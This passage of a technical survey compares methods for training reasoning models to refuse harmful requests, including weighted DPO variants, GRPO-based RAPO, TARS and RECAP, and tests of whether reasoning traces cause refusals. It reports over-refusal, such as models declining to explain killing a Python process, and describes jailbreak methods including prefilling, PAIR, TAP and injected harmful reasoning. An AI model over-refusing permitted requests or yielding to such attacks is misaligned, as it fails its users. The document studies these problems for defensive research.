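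This is a good argument against relying on the margin alone, but it doesn't show that DPO usually fails at safety. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B with refusal training and standard DPO had an ASR of only 1.00% on SORRY-Bench. The analysis also treats each response as a single choice from a list, but a real response is a sequence of tokens that shares much of its computation with other responses.

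W-DOOR adds a weight for each token $t$ in the refusal:

$$\omega_t = \left(\frac{p_t^{*}}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p_t^{*}$ is the probability that an ideally safe model would give the token, $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for it, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary. If the ideal model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the weight is 30 when $\tau$ is 1 but only about 2 when $\tau$ is 5. The largest weights should go to words that begin a refusal or turn away from a harmful answer, such as "However".

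No ideally safe model exists, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using a model trained with DPO instead. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same ratio of probabilities can locate the wrong words in a summary, so a DPO-trained model may be a useful guide to individual tokens even if it doesn't refuse reliably. But its mistakes can also carry over into the weights.

To get harmful responses for training, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and had it answer more such requests. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report substantially lower attack success rates, particularly for attacks that prefill the start of an answer or append a string of characters. The improvement on prefilled answers is unsurprising because the training examples take the same form. Zhao and colleagues also report better resistance to attacks unlike those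 in training, which matters more for the argument about generalisation.

Constantly pushing a model towards refusal could make it refuse harmless requests and damage its other abilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a loss on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. This should help preserve general ability, but it probably protects less against over-refusal, because these instructions rarely resemble harmful requests.

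### Rebalancing the chosen and rejected responses

B-DPO also changes the balance between encouraging safe responses and discouraging harmful ones, but often in the opposite direction. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model may understand one response in a pair better than the other and overfit to it.

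They measure understanding by estimating the mutual information between the prompt and the response, $I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$. Each $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, first without the prompt and then with it. A large difference means that the prompt makes the model much more certain about the response. B-DPO gives less weight to the response with the higher mutual information:

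$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is 1.5. If the chosen response has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48. The weights multiply $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ inside the DPO loss, and a further factor keeps the overall strength of the update the same as in standard DPO. The gradient for one pair is then

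$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\lambda_w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the ordinary margin. All the tokens in a response get the same weight. If a response contained reasoning and an answer, B-DPO would strengthen or weaken the push on both together, whereas AW-DPO can emphasise one over the other.

For harmful prompts, the safe response tended to have higher mutual information than the harmful one. B-DPO therefore often pushes harder against the harmful response and less towards the safe one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues criticise standard DPO for already doing this too much. Both groups report safer models, so at least one of their explanations is probably incomplete. Tracking the probabilities of both responses and of other harmful answers during training would help to show which.

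The evidence that imbalance causes overfitting is weak. Zhao, Wang and colleagues split their training pairs into a balanced half, with small differences in mutual information, and an imbalanced half, with large ones, and trained a model on each. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, training on the balanced half gave a safety score 1.28 percentage points higher on StrongREJECT, or about four of its 313 prompts, and 4 points higher on the harmful prompts in XSTest. The two halves may also have differed in subject matter or quality.

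On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT's plain requests rose from 84.03% with standard DPO to 92.01% with B-DPO, a difference of 25 prompts. The weights without the extra scaling factor gave only 85.30%, so most of the gain depended on combining the two. Resistance to the PAIR attack rose from 76% to 80%, a difference of only two prompts out of 50. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost unchanged.

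B-DPO also needs little extra compute. Estimating the mutual information added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour training run and required no judge model. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues, like STAIR's developers, used only the harmful half of XSTest, so they did not measure over-refusal.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists what each method compares or weights, where the training signal comes from, and whether the separation is in the loss or only in the choice of pairs.

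| Method | Unit of credit | Source of the signal | Is the reasoning text scored? | Is the loss split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Whole response | A preference between two responses | Not separately | No |
| AW-DPO | Reasoning trace and final answer | Harmfulness scores from GPT-4o | Yes, for harmfulness | Yes, into one loss for each segment |
| SaRO | Whole response, in pairs built to differ in when the model reflects | A rule that ranks earlier reflection higher, applied to traces written with GPT-4o | Only by the position of the reflection | No |
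| STAIR | One reasoning step or the final answer | The model's ratings of its own final answers, passed back through a search | No, steps get their value from the answers that follow | Yes, each loss covers one step |
| Safe Trigger | Whole response | Four yes-or-no indicators combined into a reward | Yes, but it counts only if the answer is safe and the check is present | No |
| W-DOOR | Single tokens in the refusal, and the harmful response | Probabilities from a DPO-trained model and the reference model | There is no reasoning trace | Yes, into learning to refuse and unlearning harm |
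| B-DPO | Chosen response and rejected response | The model's uncertainty with and without the prompt | No | No, but the two responses get different weights |

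## Reinforcement learning with separate rewards for reasoning and answer

DPO trains a model on pairs of responses that researchers collect before training begins. As the model improves, it stops making some of the mistakes in those pairs and may start making new ones that the pairs don't cover. STAIR partly solves this by collecting new pairs between rounds. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, a judge or a program scores them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. The scores can be any numbers, so researchers can score the reasoning and the answer separately and add the two scores together.

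### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Three methods that train models to reason about safety, RAPO, TARS and RECAP, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train models on mathematics. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of a response measures how it compares with the rest of its group. With $\bar{r}$ for the group's mean reward and $D$ for the standard deviation of its rewards, the advantage of response $i$ is

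$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{D}$$

Suppose that two of eight responses to a harmful prompt are refusals, with a reward of 1, and the other six comply, with a reward of −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 and each harmful response has one of −0.58. Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

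where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Clipping removes the benefit of moving that ratio far from 1 in a single update. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Every token in a response has the same advantage. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. A long reasoning trace also influences the update more than a short answer does, as in standard DPO.

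GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward, just as AW-DPO gets no preference pair from responses that are all safe or all harmful. If each response has a 1% chance of being safe, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both safe and harmful responses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that about half of the groups in their training on harmful prompts contained only unsafe responses. Developers often add a bonus for varied output to encourage exploration, but in these groups the bonus can make harmful responses more varied without making them less common.

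In tests by Chen and colleagues, fresh responses alone gave GRPO only a small advantage over DPO. Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 38% of WildJailbreak prompts before training, 35% after DPO and 30% after GRPO. Their method, Beacon, also trains the model to reproduce a safe reference response to each harmful prompt, and it reduced the figure to 2%. But fine-tuning alone on the THINKSAFE data, which supplied those reference responses, reduced it to 7%.

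### RAPO's two rewards

*RAPO* (risk-aware preference optimisation; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives safety reasoning its own reward. Despite its name, it doesn't use preference pairs. It begins with supervised fine-tuning that moves the safety reasoning into a separate paragraph at the start of the trace. There it is easy to extract and score, and it comes before the model has worked out anything harmful.

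For this warm-up, the model writes its own training examples. It first writes a safety paragraph under special instructions, then continues with the rest of the trace and the answer. The 400 harmful prompts come from Strata-Sword, a benchmark of jailbreaks at three levels of complexity. Under the instructions, the safety paragraph should be two or three sentences long for an explicit request, four to six for an indirect one such as a role play, and at least eight for a complex one such as a cipher or a multi-step task. Another 400 prompts are harmless, so that the model doesn't learn to reason about safety only when a request looks suspicious.

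In the reinforcement learning stage, the original model acts as the judge. It estimates the complexity of the prompt and gives the safety paragraph one of three rewards:

| Reward | Safety reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deals only with safety, in a depth that suits the prompt |
| 0 | Deals with safety but is too shallow or too long |
| −1 | Contains other material or is incoherent |

The judge's instructions define depth mostly as length. Suitable reasoning has two to four sentences for a simple prompt, five to eight for an indirect one and more than eight for a complex one. The prompt's length also helps determine its complexity, since a one-sentence question counts as simple and a prompt of more than four sentences counts as complex. A program that counted sentences could therefore reproduce much of this reward. The instructions include no check of whether the assessment is correct, so nine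 sentences explaining why a disguised request for a weapon is harmless could earn the full reward.

The answer reward is 1 if the answer refuses a harmful prompt or properly addresses a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

### Separate rewards but shared credit

RAPO adds the two rewards and passes only the total to GRPO. The table shows the resulting advantages for a group of four responses to a harmful prompt.

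| Safety reasoning | Final answer | Total reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable (1) | Refuses (1) | 2 | 1.34 |
| Too short (0) | Refuses (1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Suitable (1) | Complies (−1) | 0 | −0.45 |
| Too short (0) | Complies (−1) | −1 | −1.34 |

In the third response, training discourages suitable reasoning because a harmful answer followed it. In the second, it reinforces reasoning that the judge considered too short. This happens because the reasoning and the answer are scored separately but credited together, a problem AW-DPO was designed to avoid. A response with irrelevant reasoning and a refusal would have the same total as the third response, 0, although only the third response gives a harmful answer.

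Over many samples, some of these errors should average out, because suitable reasoning also appears in responses with good answers. It also makes sense for the reasoning to share the credit for the answer, since it influences what the model writes next. But the reasoning reward is already fixed when the safety paragraph ends, so applying it to later tokens only adds noise. A more precise version, which Wei and colleagues don't test, would use both rewards for the safety paragraph and only the answer reward for everything after it.

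Another problem with adding the rewards before comparing responses is that different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages, as *GDPO* (2026) points out. If all the answers in a RAPO group are refusals and half of the safety paragraphs are too short, the advantages are 1 and −1. They are the same if all the paragraphs are suitable and half of the answers are harmful. So once a model reliably refuses a prompt, the length of its safety reasoning can affect the update as strongly as the difference between refusing and complying did before.

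GDPO compares the responses on each reward separately and then adds the results. This preserves more of the differences between responses, but every token in a response still gets the same advantage. In Chen and colleagues' safety tests, GDPO did no better than GRPO.

### Does a complex prompt need more safety reasoning?

Wei and colleagues justify the reasoning reward with a theorem: the amount of safety reasoning needed to refuse a harmful prompt grows at least in proportion to the prompt's complexity. Their model represents a prompt as the average of one harmful concept, $c_0$, and $k$ harmless ones that disguise it:

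$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k)$$

The concepts are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The model's safety mechanism scores the harmful concept at $\delta$, between 0 and 1, and each harmless concept at 0. The disguised prompt therefore scores only $\delta/(k+1)$, while a refusal requires $\delta$, the score of the undisguised harmful concept.

Each of $t$ steps of safety reasoning names the harmful concept and labels it as something to refuse. The proof relies on an earlier result that a simplified form of attention can treat labelled examples in the context as training data and perform a step of gradient descent on them. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the model refuses when

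$$\frac{\delta + \eta\,t\,(1-\delta)}{k+1} \;\ge\; \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t \;\ge\; \frac{\delta}{\eta\,(1-\delta)}\,k$$

If $\delta$ and $\eta$ are both 0.5, a prompt with three harmless concepts needs at least six steps.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Averaging divides the signal of harm by $k+1$, so the model needs about $k$ times as much evidence to restore it. The proof also assumes that every step of safety reasoning has already found the harmful concept. When the concept is well disguised, finding it is the hard part, and one clear sentence might be enough after that. A model could meet the theorem's requirement by repeating "making a bomb is harmful" often enough. The theorem also doesn't cover harmless prompts, although RAPO rewards longer safety reasoning on those too when they are complex.

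Wei and colleagues also measured safety reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B before any RAPO training. They counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained a string such as "harm", "illegal", "cannot" or "avoid".

| Test prompts | Safety share of trace, harmful responses | Safety share of trace, refusals | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 17.6% | 36.8% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, disguised | 15.7% | 27.9% | 50% |
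| Strata-Sword, level 1 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| Strata-Sword, level 2 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| Strata-Sword, level 3 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

Refusals had a larger share of safety reasoning at every level. But the decision to refuse could produce the safety reasoning rather than result from it, because a model that has decided to refuse will naturally write that the request is harmful and that it cannot help. The keywords also match sentences that plan a crime, such as one about how to avoid detection.

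The theorem concerns the amount of safety reasoning, not its share of the trace. If refusals had traces of average length, they contained roughly 200 tokens of safety reasoning at level 1, 300 at level 2 and 270 at level 3. This weak trend is little evidence of how much reasoning a refusal needs. A direct test would shorten or lengthen the safety paragraph without changing its conclusion, then measure how often the model refuses.

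### What the reasoning reward adds

In the most informative experiment, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the reasoning reward alone, the answer reward alone, or both, starting each run from the same warm-up.

| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Warm-up only | 36.1% |
| Warm-up, then reasoning reward | 34.4% |
| Warm-up, then answer reward | 22.3% |
| Warm-up, then both rewards | 15.8% |

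The reasoning reward alone lowered the attack success rate by only 1.7 percentage points, which is unsurprising because that reward depends on the reasoning's length and topic but not its conclusion. The answer reward alone lowered the rate by 13.8 points, and adding the reasoning reward lowered it by a further 6.5.

The two rewards may work better together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. When every answer in a group is harmful, the answer reward provides no signal, but the reasoning reward is still higher for responses with more safety reasoning. That may eventually lead to a refusal, which the answer reward can then reinforce. However, the evidence is one run of each version on a small model, with no reported results on over-refusal. The experiment also can't show the effect of rewarding correct reasoning. There is a separate dispute about whether developers should reward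 reasoning text at all.

The judge's ratings near the end of training also suggest that suitable length isn't essential for safety. Only 22% of Qwen3-1.7B's safety paragraphs were rated suitable and 76% too shallow, yet the model had become much safer. For a DeepSeek-distilled model of similar size, 78% were rated suitable. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter judging by the Qwen models, since the original version of each model scored the trained version's reasoning.

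### RAPO's results and an outside test

On the larger Qwen3-8B, RAPO had the lowest attack success rates of the methods Wei and colleagues compared. The others included GRPO with only the answer reward and no warm-up, and IPO, which learns from preference pairs that correct unsafe steps in a trace.

| Qwen3-8B | ASR on disguised SORRY-Bench prompts | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
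|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.6% | 62.3% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 11.6% | 38.5% | 95.2% | 61.6% |
| IPO | 4.6% | 16.9% | 89.6% | 61.0% |
| RAPO | 2.7% | 7.4% | 90.4% | 60.3% |

The safety gains are large, and the classifier counted harmful content in the trace as well as in the answer. But compliance with XSTest's 250 harmless prompts fell from 99.2% to 90.4%, so refusals rose from about 2 to 24. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by 2.7 points.

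The WildJailbreak result is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the SORRY-Bench result. Of the 400 harmful prompts in RAPO's reinforcement learning stage, 300 came from the WildTeaming project, which also produced the WildJailbreak test. Most of the competing methods used the same training prompts, so the ranking is still informative.

RAPO was less robust against attacks that adapt to the model. On the two smaller models, the rewriting attacks PAIR and TAP succeeded on 14% to 19% of requests, compared with 0% and 9% for plain requests from the same benchmark. RAPO usually resisted these attacks better than competing methods. The model that rewrote the requests had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

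An independent test in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) was much less favourable. It used 2,500 harmful prompts from difficult benchmarks and 2,885 harmless ones, and four safety classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal. GPT-OSS-20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Model | ASR before RAPO | ASR after RAPO | Over-refusal before RAPO | Over-refusal after RAPO |
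|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 55.4% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

For the first two models, RAPO greatly reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal far more than the XSTest results suggested. For the other two, both measures got worse. Wei and colleagues had tested only Qwen and DeepSeek-distilled models, so different settings might have helped on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS. Settings are a less likely explanation for Qwen3-8B, which both groups tested. Its over-refusal rose by 29 points on the broader set of harmless prompts, compared with 9 on XSTest.

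### TARS: different rewards for different prompts

TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) uses different rewards for different kinds of prompts. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,600 DeepSeek-R1 responses to harmful prompts. They deliberately keep this training light. The responses needn't all be safe, because this stage is meant to teach the format and keep the model's reasoning varied, so that reinforcement learning can then strengthen the ways of reasoning that work best.

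They then run GRPO on 2,000 prompts. Some are harmful, some are ordinary requests, and some are harmless but look harmful. The reward is

$$r = f \times \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_{\text{task}} & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the response has a properly tagged reasoning trace and 0 otherwise. The safety reward comes from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates the answer for several kinds of harm. It is 1 if every rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating. The task reward, between 0 and 1, comes from a model that predicts how much people would like the answer. Apart from the tags, the reasoning has no reward of its own.

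The mixture of prompts was essential. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the safety reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter, because the model had learned to refuse with minimal reasoning. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it raised concerns about injuries and declined to give instructions. If the fine-tuning data contained empty reasoning traces, the model stopped reasoning altogether.

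Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A higher share made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Across the range, TARS gave a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal than SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning. Adding the harmless prompts that look harmful reduced over-refusal without reducing safety.

The comparison with reinforcement learning without reasoning is good evidence that reasoning helps, because both methods used the same prompts and answer rewards. The comparison with DPO is weaker, because DPO's poor results may partly reflect its high learning rate. That rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 300 times the rate for TARS and 600 times the rate Hu and colleagues used for most of their AW-DPO models. Hu and colleagues had found severe damage at a far lower rate.

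The model trained with TARS also adjusted how much it reasoned, even though TARS did not reward length. On SORRY-Bench, the model's reasoning traces averaged 290 tokens for requests for hate speech and 457 for requests for potentially unqualified advice, where the right response is less obvious. This result weakens the case for RAPO's sentence counts, although the two categories differ in topic as well as difficulty.

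In Wei and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, TARS had an attack success rate of 35.3% on WildJailbreak, nearly five times RAPO's, and answered 92.0% of harmless XSTest prompts. However, they trained TARS on RAPO's prompts instead of TARS's own prompt mixture, which is one of the main parts of the method.

### RECAP: practice in correcting bad reasoning

A model may reason well when it starts well but fail to recover from a bad start. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model responded safely to 68% of harmful requests on its own, but to only 48% when it continued from a much less safe model's reasoning. Better openings also helped less safe models, and the least safe one went from 14% to 51% when it continued from the safest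 model's reasoning.

RECAP trains models to recover from flawed reasoning. On half of the safety and over-refusal prompts, the trace already begins with up to 500 words of reasoning that leads toward the wrong response, and the model has to change course to earn a high reward. For a harmful request, a model with weak safety training writes the opening, which starts working out how to comply. For a harmless request, an overcautious model writes an opening that gives reasons to refuse. One such opening says the model should refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

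RECAP rewards only the final answer. It uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every response fails or every response succeeds. The loss covers only the tokens that the model writes after the inserted opening, so a good recovery doesn't reinforce the bad reasoning before it. This simple method separates credit within a response without a judge for the reasoning. Qi and colleagues similarly trained models on harmful answers that switch to refusals, but in RECAP the switch happens in the reasoning trace, and the model is also trained to abandon unnecessary refusals.

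Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with ordinary DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of which were mathematics problems. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged over three runs. Fortress is a set of expert-written jailbreaks about public safety and national security, with harmless prompts for comparison.

| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
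|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: safe responses | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT with harmful reasoning inserted: safe responses | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak: safe responses | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress jailbreaks: safe responses | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| XSTest: helpful responses to harmless prompts | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Fortress: helpful responses to harmless prompts | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% |

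DAPO made the model safer but less helpful on harmless prompts. RECAP made it safer still without reducing its helpfulness. RECAP also scored slightly higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, at 83.6% compared with DAPO's 82.2%. On a 14-billion-parameter model, RECAP raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 77.6% to 91.7%, while both methods scored 96.8% on XSTest.

This is better evidence of generalisation than RAPO's result on the same benchmark, because RECAP's harmful training prompts came from BeaverTails, not WildJailbreak, and the test didn't insert any reasoning. RECAP also beat DAPO on attacks that disguise requests as code, nest them in harmless scenarios or append a string found by automated search, with 79% to 88% of its responses safe, compared with 52% to 71% for DAPO. No outside group appears to have tested RECAP as Ri and colleagues tested RAPO, and its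 over-refusal results on XSTest may be similarly optimistic.

The flawed openings seem to cause the improvement. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no insertion, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing. Inserting a flawed opening for every harmful prompt also worked less well than inserting one for only some, because the model had no practice starting its own safety reasoning. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning partway through in 74% of traces, compared with 44% for DAPO.

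In a harsher attack, Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with harmful reasoning, so the model had to go straight to its answer. The 8-billion-parameter RECAP model still answered safely 98% of the time, compared with 70% for DAPO. This is strong protection against tampering, but the only written reasoning in these responses argued for complying, so the refusals can't have followed from it. RECAP may have taught the model to correct its reasoning when it can and otherwise disregard it.

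## Whether the reasoning produces the refusal, and whether to reward it

Training a model to write safety reasoning usually makes it safer, but that doesn't mean the reasoning causes the model to refuse. Training on reasoning traces changes the same parameters that produce the answer, so it could sharpen the model's immediate reaction to a request while the trace itself has little effect on the answer. This matters for AW-DPO, which applies part of its training signal to the trace. To test whether the trace affects the answer, researchers have to remove it, hold it fixed or alter it, and check whether the answer changes.

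### Removing the trace

Hu and colleagues ran one such test, apparently on Llama-3.2-3B. They added a thinking tag to the end of each SORRY-Bench prompt to try to make the model skip its reasoning. The average ASR rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%, which they present as robustness to an attack. The table converts their percentages into numbers of harmful responses.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Harmful responses, normal prompt | Harmful responses, tag added |
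|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 440 | 5 | 8 |
| Writing styles | 2,640 | 7 | 14 |
| Persuasion | 2,200 | 2 | 11 |
| Encodings | 1,760 | 24 | 17 |
| Other languages | 2,200 | 16 | 20 |
| All | 9,240 | 54 | 70 |

If the model did skip its reasoning, it stayed almost as safe without it. AW-DPO would then have mainly improved the model's automatic refusals, and the safety assessment in the reasoning trace would have contributed little to most of them. Before preference training, the same model gave about 700 harmful responses even though it was reasoning. The version trained on plain refusals and DPO, which never learned to write safety reasoning, gave 96.

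The reasoning may still have contributed something. Without it, harmful responses rose from 30 to 53 across all prompts except encoded ones. The largest relative increase was on persuasion prompts, where assessing the request should help most. Harmful responses to encoded prompts fell, perhaps because a model that doesn't reason is less likely to work out a cipher. These are small counts from a single model.

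However, Hu and colleagues don't report how often the model skipped its reasoning. Fine-tuning had taught it to begin every response with a trace, so it could have started a new one after the added tag. Its MMLU accuracy stayed at about 48.5%, but this doesn't show whether it skipped the reasoning, because training on rationales hadn't improved its MMLU accuracy. The lengths of the responses would show whether the tag worked. Repeating the test on the model before AW-DPO would show whether preference training had made refusals less dependent on the trace, as the separate answer loss plausibly could.

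A reflexive refusal uses no extra tokens and still works if someone tampers with the reasoning trace, as RECAP's refusals did when Peng and colleagues replaced all the reasoning. But AW-DPO's rationale is that models should refuse because they have understood the request, and a model that refuses equally well without reasoning gives no evidence that it refuses for this reason.

### Fixing the trace

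One can also hold the trace constant, rather than remove it, and measure how much the answers still vary. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* did this with four open models and 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, each model wrote five traces, then five answers after each trace.

Suppose that an answer $s$ is 1 if it complies and 0 if it refuses, and that $q_c$ is the chance of compliance after trace $c$. The variance of the answers to one prompt then splits into two parts:

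$$\text{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[q_c(1-q_c)\big] + \text{Var}_c(q_c)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the trace is complete. The second comes from differences between traces. If half of the traces always lead to refusal and the other half always lead to compliance, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it comes from differences between traces. If every trace leads to refusal with probability 0.5, the total is also 0.25, but all of it remains after the trace is complete.

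The study scored compliance on a graded scale and measured variation by standard deviation. Holding the reasoning trace fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused.

This is good evidence that the words in the trace affect the answer. The model starts every trace from the same prompt and internal state, so any difference in outcome must come from the words it wrote. But the test is informative only for prompts with mixed outcomes. If a model always refuses a prompt, the test can't show whether the reasoning was essential or irrelevant.

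The researchers then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome was settled. They selected prompts for which the trace decided the outcome, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model finish each truncated trace ten times. The outcome became fixed gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, but often after the first sentence in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

One of the prompts asked for help with identity theft. When the trace began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1. When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0. A Qwen model distilled from the same teacher scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two openings. The first opening treats the crime as a problem to solve and the second treats it as somebody else's request, but neither assesses the harm. The rest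 of the trace follows from that framing. So the reasoning does cause the refusal here, but in much the same shallow way as the first few tokens of an answer do after ordinary refusal training.

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, whereas the distilled model learned by imitating reasoning traces. This may explain the contrast between them, since a model that learns by imitation may write out deliberation without using it to decide its answer. But the models also differ in size and in many other ways, so the study can't show that training caused the contrast.

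### How much the later reasoning changes

Ri and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a similar set of models. They trained a linear probe on a model's internal state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was between 76% and 88%. The first token alone predicted almost nothing, so the information came from the model's processing of the prompt.

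They also cut traces at different points and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers. This is 1 for an even split and 0 for full agreement. The average was already below 0.2 when only the first fifth of the trace remained. A model that gave the same outcome 19 times out of 20 would score 0.19.

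These two tests alone don't establish Ri and colleagues' inference that the later reasoning mostly rationalises an outcome that is already settled. A model that reliably reasoned its way to the right decision would be equally predictable. Similarly, a student who always solves an equation correctly reaches the same answer every time, and an observer could predict that answer from the question, but the student's working still produces it.

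In a more direct test, they sampled 32 responses per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether most of each set refused. The majority outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where reasoning changed the outcome, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often, so reasoning didn't make the models better at telling the two apart.

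Ri and colleagues also looked for switches between refusal and compliance within the traces. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from before and after each switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the answers. When a switch did make a difference, it almost always moved the answers in the same direction as the text. Real deliberation therefore seems to happen only rarely in these models.

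These results are reasonably consistent. The prompt settles most outcomes, and when it doesn't, the opening of the trace often does. The results give only weak support for treating the reasoning as a single segment, because one weight for the whole trace rewards or penalises hundreds of tokens when perhaps one sentence made the difference. STAIR's comparison of single steps suits this pattern better in principle, but Ri and colleagues found that STAIR and THINKSAFE, which train models on their own traces, reduced the number of switches that affected the answer. AW-DPO also trains on the model's own traces, so it might have the same effect, but nobody appears to have measured this.

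### Refusals lost just before the answer

A different pattern gives AW-DPO much better support. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained a probe to estimate a model's likelihood of refusing from its internal state, and applied the probe to every token of the prompt and the trace. In several reasoning models with weak safety training, the score rose as the model processed a harmful request and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, around the tag that closes the trace, and the model complied. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

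The researchers trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect talk about harm. A high score in the middle of a trace could mean only that the model has detected a crime, not that it is likely to refuse. The researchers therefore also tested the effect of switching off attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the trace. Switching off about 3% of heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. This supports the idea that something suppresses the refusal at that point, though damage to the model could also explain part of the fall.

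Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. More reasoning before the answer made these models less safe, even though they seemed to recognise the harm in their reasoning.

The researchers also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. For each prompt, they subtracted the refusal score at the end of the trace from its highest score, then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest differences. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

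| Training data | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 38% |
| 700 examples with the largest drops | 6% | 6% |
| All examples (about 40,000) | 2% | 1% |

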